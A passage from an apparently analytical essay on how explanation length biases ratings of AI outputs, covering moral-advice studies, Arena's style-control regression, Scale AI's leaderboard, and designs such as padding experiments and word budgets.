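The ratings were practically equal, and only the online participants' votes showed a significant preference. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used the same dilemmas in a larger experiment. People chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when they didn't know the source and 46.8% when they did. Disclosing the source therefore lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points, more than its 3.7-point lead over an even split without disclosure.

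Closer matching did not consistently shrink GPT-4's lead. The online participants' 60% vote in the first study amounts to a lead of about 2.0 out of ten, close to GPT-4's 2.10 lead over the students on agreement. The 53.7% vote in the larger experiment amounts to a lead of only about 0.7, but this may have little to do with the matching, since Appiah is a professional philosopher who writes for a newspaper and the earlier study used undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found similar results without giving the model an example to imitate.

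The average lengths were close, but the lengths within each pair may not have been. The standard deviation was 103 words for Appiah's replies and 54 for GPT-4's. If the lengths of the two replies to a dilemma were unrelated, they would typically differ by about 90 words, more than a quarter of the average reply. The researchers could have matched the lengths within each pair. Anyone with the data could still check whether people tended to vote for the longer reply.

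GPT-4 also imitated Appiah's format better than his substance. Appiah's example, about parents who planned to disinherit children for marrying outside the faith, discusses Jewish inheritance law and the views of Maimonides. In its reply to a man hiding a trust fund from his spouse, GPT-4 cites no comparable authority and warns that dishonesty can "amplify into a chasm of mistrust". These are only two replies to different questions, but Meincke and colleagues noticed a similar difference in the main experiment. In four dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice were less willing to choose it than others were before seeing any advice. Appiah had given clear directions in those dilemmas, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

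Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that participants judged both the advice and its delivery, and that their study cannot separate the two. Terwiesch and Meincke suggest that GPT-4 may have done well because its training on human feedback made it agreeable. In that case, people might rate its advice more highly for being agreeable, even if it is no better reasoned.

A 2025 study by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues found a clearer advantage for AI. In the first experiment, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the second, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on similar qualities, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*.

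Scientific American's account mentions no control for length or wording, so it is unclear whether Dillion and colleagues used one. Without knowing that, we can't tell from their results whether the ratings reflect reasoning or style. Meincke and colleagues also raise the separate concern that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in the test.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. The timings in the study by Terwiesch and Meincke give some support to this worry. The online voters spent a median of 29 minutes on about ten dilemmas each. If the other dilemmas were about as long as the trust fund dilemma, finishing in that time meant reading roughly 300 words a minute, which left no time to think or to fill in the survey at the end. The academics and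 clergy who voted took longer, reading at the equivalent of about 200 words a minute, and did not significantly prefer GPT-4. There were only 12 of them, though, so we can't conclude that slower reading removes the preference.

People might also follow moral advice without paying much attention to its reasons. *Justification optional* reports an experiment in which people accepted advice on a moral dilemma no more readily with reasons than without them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. The experiment measured decisions rather than ratings, so people might still have rated the advice with reasons more highly.

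### What a length cap changes

A length cap can make texts similar in length, but it also changes what the model says. With more space, GPT-4 might have included an exception, an objection or a third reason in its answer about the robbery. The cap might raise an answer's ratings by excluding its weakest points, or lower them by leaving no room for a necessary qualification.

Comparing texts capped at a certain length shows which writer people prefer at that length, but they might prefer a different one in ordinary use. Aharoni and colleagues considered this when they decided not to shorten GPT-4's answers further. They also told only GPT-4 to be direct and to stay within a maximum length. Giving both writers the same instructions would be fairer, although they might still use the space differently.

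Alternatively, researchers could leave the model's instructions unchanged, collect many unrestricted texts, and select pairs of equal length. But a student who writes 400 characters when asked for a few sentences may be more interested in the question than one who writes 200. The selected texts would then come from unusually keen students, and perhaps include unusually brief answers from the model.

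A more informative experiment would combine each writer's reasons with each writer's style. For the robbery, the student's reasons in GPT-4's style might be:

> This act is wrong. The man has harmed an innocent person, who will suffer lasting effects whether or not he fired the weapon. Furthermore, his sole motive was to finance an addiction.

GPT-4's reasons in the student's style might be:

> It's wrong because he threatened someone's life, and people have a right to feel safe and make their own choices. Spending the money on drugs just keeps the addiction and harm going.

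Both of these invented versions have 32 words. Researchers would shorten the two originals to the same length and have people rate all four. If people preferred the two formal versions, regardless of whose reasons they contained, that would be good evidence for the claim in the reply's title. If they preferred the two versions with GPT-4's reasons, GPT-4's advantage would come from the content. Before the ratings, someone who didn't know the experiment's purpose should check that each rewrite kept the original reasons. That person might well question whether a right to "make their own choices" is the same as a right to "personal autonomy".

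## How length differences distort comparisons between models

Most studies that compare models don't limit how much each one writes. If length itself raises ratings, the model that writes more gets an advantage, which can be large enough to change which model appears to explain best.

### The size of the distortion

When two models differ in both quality and length, the difference between their average ratings is

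observed gap = quality gap + (length effect × length gap)

The quality gap is how much the two models' ratings would differ if their texts were equally long. Readers may respond to percentage increases in length, so it makes sense to measure the length gap in doublings.

Suppose model A's explanations deserve 3.6 out of 5 and have 60 words, model B's deserve 3.5 and have 180, and a length halo adds 0.2 points per doubling. B's explanations are three times as long, which is about 1.58 doublings (log₂ 3), so B gains 0.2 × 1.58, or about 0.32 points, relative to A. Raters then give A 3.60 and B 3.82, so B seems to lead by 0.22 although A is better by 0.10.

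The same bonus can also hide a real lead or exaggerate one:

| Case | Deserved: 60-word model | Deserved: 180-word model | Rated: 60-word model | Rated: 180-word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed lead | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.82 |
| Hidden lead | 3.80 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| Exaggerated lead | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.92 |

In the first case, B would have needed only 85 words to catch up, far fewer than 180, because half a doubling in length is worth 0.1 points.

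The halo of 0.2 points per doubling is an assumption. The halo that Weisberg and colleagues found would be about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, although they did not measure it per doubling. If the halo were 0.1 instead of 0.2, B would still be ahead by 0.06.

Recruiting more raters doesn't help. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap is 0.20 with 50 ratings per model, so B's lead of 0.22 would be inconclusive. With 1,000 ratings per model, the standard error is about 0.045, and a careful researcher would report a highly significant lead for the wrong model.

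### How much models differ in length

This matters for comparisons between models because models write different amounts. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) sent 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some were factual questions, some asked for a single line of code, and some were too vague to answer, such as "help". The models' responses were chat replies, not explanations in the narrow sense. For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest sufficient reply and counted how many more characters each model used. They then took each model's median for each of the three kinds of prompt and averaged the medians.

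The average ranged from 23 extra characters (about four words) for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 (about 270 words) for GLM-4.5. Models from the same company also differed. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 97 extra characters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 285 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 333. Borisov and colleagues report that newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models and was not statistically significant.

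Which model is wordier depends on the prompt, so a single wordiness figure for each model would not be enough to correct its ratings. On the vague prompts, GPT-5 used a median of 273 extra characters and Grok 4.1 Fast used 27. On the factual questions, GPT-5 used 9 and Grok 4.1 Fast used 263.

*WatChat* (Chandra, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations written by people and by GPT-4. The 25 people, recruited from computer science departments and programming forums, explained surprising behaviour in JavaScript and in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. GPT-4 got essentially the same instructions and wrote five explanations for each of the 11 scenarios. Its explanations averaged 1,343 characters, and the people's averaged 272. Four of the researchers checked the explanations for false claims and judged 35% of GPT-4's incorrect, compared with 6% of the people's.

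Part of that difference in errors may come from length, since a longer text usually contains more claims that could be wrong. If every 272 characters carried an independent 6% risk of a false claim, a text of 1,343 characters would contain at least one about 26% of the time. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions than the GPT-4 of late 2023.

Chandra and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the explanations, so we don't know whether readers would have preferred GPT-4's. But GPT-4's were about five times as long, or 2.3 doublings. If each doubling raised ratings by 0.2 points, as in the example above, the extra length would add 0.46 points on a five-point scale, which might offset quite a few errors that readers couldn't spot.

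### Style control, step by step

Researchers can try to remove the length bonus after collecting the ratings. The best-known method, style control, estimates how models would compare with length, formatting or tone held equal. LMSYS, the research group that started the chatbot voting site now run by Arena, introduced it in a 2024 post, *Does style matter?* The site's votes cover chat replies of every kind, not just explanations.

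The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, β, and turns the difference between two strengths into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>))

If models A and B have equal strengths, each wins half the votes. If A's strength is higher by 0.5, A wins 62%, and if it is higher by 1, A wins 73%. These percentages depend only on the difference in strength, so a leaderboard has to fix one model's score at an arbitrary value and measure the others from there.

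Style control adds the length of the two replies. For each vote, LMSYS computes

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

with length in tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Replies of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. A reply three times as long as its rival gets 0.5, and no reply can get more than 1. LMSYS then normalises this number so that it can compare length with other features, such as the number of headings.

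The length difference, multiplied by a coefficient γ, joins the difference in strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ × length difference))

A computer then finds the strengths and the value of γ that make the actual votes most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one row per vote. Each row has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right, a 0 for every other model, and the length difference.

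An invented example with two models shows what the extra term does. (It leaves out the normalisation.)

| Votes | Length difference | Wins for A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 where A's reply is three times as long | 0.5 | 180 | 60% |
| 100 where the replies are equally long | 0 | 45 | 45% |
| All 400 | – | 225 | 56% |

Without the length term, A ranks first, because its 56% of the votes gives it a strength 0.25 above B's. With the term, the regression can fit both rows exactly, and B ranks first. A's strength must be 0.20 below B's to match the votes on equally long replies, and γ must be 1.21 to account for A winning 60% when it writes more.

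The value of γ comes from comparing votes between the same two models. If γ is positive, A does better against B when A's reply is unusually long. γ is therefore closer to a within-source correlation than to a pooled one, and the tendency of better models to write more does not inflate it.

The adjusted ranking is best read as a prediction of which model would win if both replies had the same length. LMSYS describes the adjusted strengths as closer to a model's "intrinsic ability", which is a slight overstatement because voters may also reward flattery or a confident manner, and the adjustment doesn't remove those effects. The prediction also depends heavily on the votes where the replies had similar lengths. In the example, A's adjusted strength is based on 100 votes. If those were mostly on short factual questions, and A is weak at facts, style control would make A look worse than it is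 on everything else.

### What happened to the rankings

LMSYS fitted the model with length alone, with three kinds of formatting alone, and with both. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emoji and tone to the model. The table gives the coefficients for length and formatting.

| Feature | 2024: length only | 2024: formatting only | 2024: both | 2025: both, plus emoji and tone |
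|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If the normalised features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer relative to its rival wins about 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. The advantage is modest, but a wordy model has it in nearly every vote.

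Controlling for length reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, while controlling for formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length. Longer replies tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists is probably a preference for longer replies, or for something else that comes with them.

Here is how some of the models moved in 2024:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Length and formatting controlled |
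|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Five models shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking. With length controlled, they ranged from fifth to 15th. Grok 2 mini fell the furthest, but such a large drop was unusual. Of the 20 models that LMSYS lists, 18 moved by three places or fewer when only length was controlled, including five that did not move. When many models have nearly the same score, a small adjustment can move one of them past many others.

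Length was not always the main reason for a change in rank. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when length was controlled but eight when only formatting was controlled, so it seems to have lost votes mostly because its replies were plainly formatted. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its rank stayed at six overall and improved by one place on the harder prompts.

When Chen and colleagues controlled for formatting, length, emoji and tone together in 2025, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick did worse and Claude 3.7 did better. The length coefficient was about eight times the largest positive coefficient for tone, which was 0.029 for "very positive". But if they also normalised the tone labels, a rare tone would get a small coefficient even if voters cared about it a lot.

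An independent analysis shows why the model strengths have to be in the regression. Liu (2026) took about 98,000 usable votes from a set that LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, had released, and predicted the winners from 11 features of style without telling the regression which models had written the replies. Word count was the strongest predictor. However, its coefficient dropped from 0.58 to 0.14 in votes between models with similar overall win rates. Most of the apparent effect of length in the raw votes therefore seems to come from better models writing more. (Liu's coefficients aren't comparable with Arena's, because the features are different.)

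In votes between evenly matched models, the style features ranked a random win above a random loss only 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner in these votes is therefore too strong.

### Arena's current rankings

Arena still uses the method. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry model with extra features for style control, and the code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can run it on their own votes. In 2026, Arena released its full history of leaderboards, including versions with and without style control for text, images that users upload, web search and documents.

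Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for web search because style affected those votes differently from chat votes. This implies that the style-controlled ranking was already the default for chat. It also suggests that researchers should not apply a length coefficient from chat to explanations.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new setting, in which an ordinary conversation with one chatbot turns into a comparison of two. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias, as it had for length.

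### A second leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies nearly the same method to another set of votes on chat replies. Scale AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, occasionally asks users of its chat application to compare the model they are talking to with another chosen at random. Users can pick a winner or declare a tie. Replies 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and replies 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures are not adjusted for any tendency of better models to write more.

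Scale AI's regression includes length, formatting and loading time. The changes reached the top of the table:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | All three controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest replies and lost the most in the adjusted ranking. The top model changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary ranking to GPT-5 Chat in the adjusted one.

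Some of the difference may come from how Scale AI measures length. It uses the difference in tokens, so replies of 520 and 500 tokens are treated the same as replies of 40 and 20. If voters care less about extra words in a reply that is already long, this measure could overcorrect the scores of models that often write very long replies. Arena's relative measure avoids that problem, but it may undercorrect if voters reward each extra paragraph equally.

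Scale AI also found that users preferred replies that took longer to load. It suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Perhaps they did, but slower models may also just write better replies, and Scale AI acknowledges that factors it did not measure could explain the result. The same caution applies to length. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case γ would include some of the benefit of the explanation. (Whether researchers should adjust for length at all is a separate question.)

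### What a study of explanations would need

Researchers who collect pairwise votes on explanations could use Arena's code almost unchanged. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent is

rating = model + γ × log₂(length) + rater + item + noise

where the item is the question, film or dilemma that the explanation is about. The rater term allows for some people scoring everything higher than others do. The item term allows for some questions being harder. Hard questions may produce explanations that are both longer and worse, and without an item term this could hide a length halo completely.

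To separate these terms, each rater should score explanations by several models, and each model should explain every item. The film study by Wardatzky and colleagues did not meet the first condition because each participant saw explanations from only one prompt. A prompt that happened to get generous participants would have looked better than it was.

People may also differ in how much they like length. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) computed separate model rankings for 115 active users of Arena's site, because an average over all users hides individual preferences. If half of the raters like long explanations and half dislike them, γ could be close to zero, and the adjustment would not correct for either group's preference. A study with enough ratings per person could estimate a separate γ for each rater.

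The small number of items is a bigger problem. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, Arena's prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, so nearly every vote adds a new pair of lengths. Studies of explanations usually show the same few texts to many people. Aharoni and colleagues, for example, had 286 people compare ten pairs of moral explanations. This produced about 2,860 comparisons but only ten differences in length, and recruiting more participants would not have added any.

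A rough calculation shows how many texts one might need. In the study of replies to patients, the lengths of the AI replies had a standard deviation of 27% of their average, or about 0.4 doublings. Suppose one model's explanations vary that much in length, and their quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With *n* explanations in total, the standard error of γ is then about 0.4 / (0.4 × √*n*), or 1/√*n*, even with enough raters to average out their individual noise.

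With 20 explanations, the standard error of γ is 0.22, so a halo of 0.2 per doubling of length would be undetectable. With 100, the error is 0.10, and the halo would be barely detectable. But correcting the comparison between A and B means multiplying γ by 1.58 doublings, which raises the error to 0.16, more than A's true lead of 0.10. Reducing the error to 0.05, half of A's lead, would take about 1,000 explanations. Few studies have that many, although *ACORN* has 3,500.

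### When one model always writes more

Even 1,000 explanations may not be enough if the two models' lengths don't overlap. In the extreme case, every explanation by A has 60 words, every one by B has 180, and the ratings show only that B's average is 0.22 higher. If there is no length halo, B is better by 0.22. If the halo is 0.14 per doubling, the models are equal, and if it is 0.2, A is better by 0.10. No statistical method can determine which is true from these ratings, because all three fit them equally well.

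Each model's explanations usually vary a little in length, so the regression can estimate γ, the effect of length on ratings. But if A's explanations range from 40 to 80 words and B's from 150 to 210, there are no ratings of explanations of the same length from both models. The regression estimates how ratings change with length inside each range, then extrapolates across the gap from 80 to 150 words, which is valid only if ratings change in the same way there.

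Suppose the halo is 0.2 per doubling up to 120 words and then stops because readers no longer notice extra length. A is truly better by 0.10, but B gains 0.2 over A from length, so the ratings are 3.60 for A and 3.70 for B. A researcher who estimates γ from A's short explanations gets 0.2, subtracts 0.32 from B's rating, and concludes that A is better by 0.22. One who estimates γ from B's long explanations gets zero, subtracts nothing, and concludes that B is better by 0.10. Pooling the two models gives an answer between these, with a standard error that doesn't include the error from assuming that γ is the same at all lengths.

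It would be difficult to adjust for length in the explanations that Chandra and colleagues collected, because very few explanations by people would be long enough to compare with GPT-4's. The standard deviation of length was 186 characters for people's explanations and 379 for GPT-4's. An explanation of 800 characters, about halfway between the two averages, would be almost three standard deviations above the people's average and nearly one and a half below GPT-4's.

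A lack of overlap in reply length between two models is less of a problem on a leaderboard with dozens of models, because some of the others write replies of intermediate length. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-4.5 may rarely write replies of similar length, but each overlaps with other models that overlap with one another. The adjustment for length still assumes that length has the same effect on votes for all of them.

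In a study with two or three models, researchers should at least plot the lengths of each model's explanations before adjusting for length, and report how many explanations fall in the range that the models share. If hardly any do, they could ask each model for explanations of about 60, 120 and 180 words, as well as at its usual length. Raters could then compare the models directly at each length, which would also show whether one model is better only when it can write more.

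## When controlling for length removes real quality

Controlling for length can remove credit that readers were right to give. A second reason, an exception or a worked step can improve an explanation, and each adds words. A model that explains better only when it can write more may therefore still be the better model.

The extra content is a mediator in such cases, and statisticians warn more generally against adjusting for anything the treatment has changed. Here the treatment is the choice of model, which affects the length of the explanations.

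### Explanations that sell the greener option

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller make this argument about their own data. They had 529 people state their preferences and then choose one of four instant coffees or hotels that matched them. Two of the four had a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging. An LLM explained each recommendation in two sentences and at most 50 words. The four groups of participants saw different wording about the environment.

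| Treatment of the environment | Mean words | People who chose a greener item |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 34.1 | 51% |
| Attribute named plainly | 29.0 | 54% |
| Benefit described | 37.2 | 69% |
| Other customers' choices described | 36.7 | 67% |

In Halimeh and colleagues' study, the two wordings that changed people's choices were about eight words longer than the plain one, because describing how recyclable packaging reduces landfill takes more words than just naming the packaging. They did not adjust their main results for length because the extra words were part of the treatment, and holding length equal would have removed some of what they were testing.

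That is a good answer to the study's question of whether these wordings change choices, but it doesn't rule out that any eight extra words would have worked. The robustness check mentioned earlier was run for this reason. It found no clear link between relative length and choice among the three groups that read about the environment (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84).

They add that even 1.84 is too small to explain their results, because it is below the estimated effects of the two longer wordings. That is true compared with the group that read nothing about the environment (2.39 and 1.89). But the comparison with the plain wording isolates how the attribute was presented, and there the odds ratio for describing other customers' choices is 1.75, less than 1.84. They also don't give the unit of length for the 1.24. If it were one word, an eight-word difference would multiply the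 odds by about 5.6, and if it were ten words, by only about 1.2.

The mean lengths are better evidence. The plainly worded explanations were five words shorter than those that left out the environment, yet the two groups made nearly the same choices. People who read the plain wording also agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them choose, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. They also saw a badge beside the greener items, unlike the group whose explanations left out the environment, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. It also seems unlikely that eight words of padding would raise the share of greener choices from 54% to 69%.

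*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) has an even clearer case of content that can't be separated from length, though its texts were patient case histories rather than explanations. The researchers measured how much the texts improved with a cognitive formulation, which is an account of the thoughts and habits that keep a patient's problem going. For the item about threat, adding length to the regression removed 65% of the improvement. The researchers point out that "the content is the additional words", so cutting the words would cut the threat as well. For the items about the patient's coping strategies and negative beliefs, the same adjustment left more than 90% of the improvement.

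### One useful reason

Suppose two models each explain 100 film recommendations. Every explanation gives either one reason in 13 words or two reasons in 26, like the short and informative versions for *The Salt Road*. Raters give explanations with one reason a 3.2 and those with two a 3.6, because the second reason is useful to them and length itself has no effect.

| Model | Explanations rated 3.2 (13 words) | Explanations rated 3.6 (26 words) | Mean rating |
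|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 3.28 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 3.52 |

B leads A by 0.24, and that lead reflects a real difference in quality. A researcher then adds length to the regression. Within each model, the 26-word explanations score 0.4 higher than the 13-word ones, so the estimated effect of length is 0.4 per doubling. B's explanations are 0.6 doublings longer than A's on average, so the adjustment removes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 from B's lead and leaves the two models tied.

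The tie correctly shows that the two models' explanations are equally good when both give two reasons. But B finds a second reason four times as often as A, and anyone choosing between the models would want to know that.

The reply to this argument is that the second reasons could have been padding, as in the padded version for *The Salt Road*. If raters were fooled by it and still gave 3.6, every number in the table would stay the same, including B's lead of 0.24, but B wouldn't deserve that lead. Adjusting for length would then give the right answer, because a researcher who left length out would count padding as quality.

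We can't decide whether to adjust for length from ratings and word counts alone. We also have to find out what the extra words contain, and if we always adjust, or never do, we are only guessing at that.

Both versions of the example have some support. In the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, explanations that cited made-up tastes did well, which shows that raters can reward words that contain no true information. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports the other version, although automatic judges did the scoring and the texts were short answers to questions. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But three sets of answers that averaged about 520 characters scored 0.868 overall, no better than the 0.875 for three sets that averaged about 230. The researchers conclude that the longer answer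 to a question tended to cover more of the marking criteria, and that the judges were rewarding this coverage. People who rate their satisfaction usually have no list of criteria.

### Instructions that settle the matter in advance

Raters may favour long or short explanations because they were instructed to. In *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) collected 9,747 explanations that paid workers wrote for answers to everyday questions about causes and effects. Other workers rated each explanation from one to five stars. They were instructed to give more stars to explanations with relevant and more detailed statements, and few to uninformative or nonsensical ones.

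Raters who follow those instructions will produce a correlation between length and ratings even if they dislike long texts. The instructions don't reward padding, since the detail has to be relevant, and raters gave low scores to detailed statements that failed to explain the answer. But the instructions fit poorly with the researchers' own definition of a good explanation as a "minimal set" of relevant statements. They also influenced later explanations, because the researchers invited workers with high average ratings to contribute more. Brassard and colleagues advise against using the stars to measure any single quality, such as relevance or thoroughness.

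Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, built the opposite preference into a formula. Their system turns a list of the features behind a prediction, such as the floor area of a house, into a short explanation. GPT-4o grades the explanation for accuracy, completeness and fluency, which here means similarity to the style of handwritten examples. A word count determines the grade for conciseness. Each explanation has a budget, equal to the number of features multiplied by a maximum number of words per feature. It gets 4 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it reaches twice the budget. In between, the grade is

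4 × (2 − words / budget)

With two features and 15 words allowed for each, the budget is 30 words, and a 45-word explanation scores 2. Because the budget grows with the number of features, the formula penalises wordiness rather than thoroughness. Zytek and colleagues justify the formula with their belief that users prefer shorter explanations when all else is equal.

The formula can decide which prompt wins:

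| Prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total | Total without conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 | 10.47 |
| Five handwritten examples | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 | 10.04 |

The prompt with examples scores highest by a wide margin when conciseness is included. If conciseness is left out, the highest score goes to the prompt that produced fully accurate and complete explanations. The comparison is a little unfair to that prompt, because the length budget came from the handwritten examples and nothing else in the model's input indicated it. Zytek and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had marked some accurate explanations as inaccurate, so the real loss of accuracy may be smaller than measured.

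*Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports that low-quality LLM explanations fail mainly because they aren't concise, and only rarely because of word choice or cohesion. A study that used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale would almost certainly have missed this, because the scale has no item for wordiness. Researchers should therefore publish the exact instructions they gave raters, along with any correlation between length and ratings.

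### Asking what the words add

Researchers can tell content from padding by asking raters about each, as Brassard and colleagues did for *ACORN*. The answers indicate whether readers think the extra words are useful.

| Source of explanations | New information (0–3) | Share with unnecessary information | Overall rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, CoS-E collection | 0.32 | 41% | 1.89 |
| Workers, *COPA-SSE* | 0.84 | 33% | 2.38 |
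| GPT-3.5, general questions | 1.00 | 4% | 3.20 |
| Workers, ECQA collection | 1.29 | 11% | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5, cause-and-effect questions | 1.75 | 0% | 4.21 |
| Workers, cause-and-effect questions | 1.94 | 1% | 4.32 |

The sources with the most new information mostly had the least unnecessary information. Both kinds add words, so a regression on length would not distinguish them, although raters clearly did.

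Unnecessary information accounted for 9% of the statistical model's power to predict the overall rating, against 58% for new information. This may understate how much people dislike padding, because only 17% of the explanations contained anything unnecessary, too few for it to explain much of the variation in ratings.

The method is expensive. Five raters answered eight questions about each of 3,500 explanations, for a total of 140,000 ratings. Raters agreed less about new information (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44) and unnecessary information (0.43) than about the overall rating (0.61). A rater's answers to the different questions may also not be independent. *JudgmentBench* cites research on halo effects in this kind of scoring, where a rater's general impression of a text influences the scores for individual criteria. Someone who likes a long explanation may therefore report that it contains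 a lot of new information.

### Padding against content at equal length

The padding experiment suggested earlier measures how much of a longer explanation's higher rating is a halo effect from length itself, without relying on raters to report what they value. Suppose people rate the short *Salt Road* explanation 3.2, the padded one 3.3 and the informative one 3.6. Length alone then accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4-point gain, or a quarter, and content accounts for the rest.

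*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) uses a version of this design that researchers could borrow, although it tested an automatic measure of chatbot replies, not people's ratings of explanations. The study lengthened real replies by set proportions, adding irrelevant passages from replies to other prompts, repetition of existing text, or new and relevant evidence. Irrelevant passages and repetition changed the score only slightly, while new evidence raised it much more.

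An experiment with people would ideally test repetition and irrelevance separately. Readers will probably notice and resent an irrelevant sentence, but a wordy model is more likely to repeat itself in slightly different words. A study that used only irrelevant padding could find no halo effect from length and wrongly conclude that length control is unnecessary.

Preparing the texts takes the most work. Someone has to write the padding, and someone else should check that it adds no reasons and matches the tone of the rest. The result then applies to that padding, which may be clumsier than the padding models write on their own.

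### A budget for every model

Researchers can also give all the models the same word limit and collect new ratings. This shows which model explains best in the space available, so it suits an app that has room for only 40 words. But it has the same drawbacks as the character caps in the moral studies.

Models also don't keep to their word budgets very well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with short explanations of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for analysing a neural network's internal activity. Instructions to use 15, 30 and 60 words produced averages of 23, 29 and 35 words, so quadrupling the budget made the explanations only about one and a half times as long. The extra words helped a little, raising accuracy on an automatic ranking test from 57.3% to 58.9% and then 60.2%. Researchers who use budgets should report the actual lengths.

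Collecting new human ratings is the expensive part of using a word budget, so researchers may skip it. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* scored its 30-to-40-word explanations automatically instead of asking people to vote again. A word budget can show what people prefer at equal length only if people rate the new texts.

### What readers can do with an explanation

If an explanation is meant to help someone predict what a system will do, or catch its mistakes, researchers can measure directly how well it does so. They then don't need to correct for length, because extra words that don't help the reader don't raise the score.

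*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted how another model would answer the second question in each pair, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first. An explanation that quoted the most influential sentence in the passage raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 13.8 percentage points on average. Quoting three sentences raised it by 16.9 points.

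When the explanation quoted one sentence and also listed that sentence's most important words, the gain was only 8.6 points, even though the text was longer. When an LLM rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain was about two points. Extra length helped when it added more of the passage and hurt when it repeated part of a sentence already quoted.

People might not respond as GPT-5-mini did. In the same researchers' earlier experiment, seeing an explanation raised people's accuracy by only two points. There is also some doubt about what the predictions measure. The step-by-step reasoning of one model, Llama 3, raised the accuracy of predictions about its own answers by 24.0 points and about other models' answers by 18.2. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, not about how Llama 3 in particular would behave.

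An advantage of testing whether readers catch errors is that an answer's correctness doesn't depend on how well the explanation reads. But these tests need many questions with known answers, and the experiment by Friedman and colleagues showed that a handful of planted errors is too few to compare explanations of different lengths. Performance also can't replace ratings when the goal is to satisfy readers. In the sustainable-choice study, the plain wording made people rate the explanations as more helpful but didn't change what they chose.

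### Reading two results together

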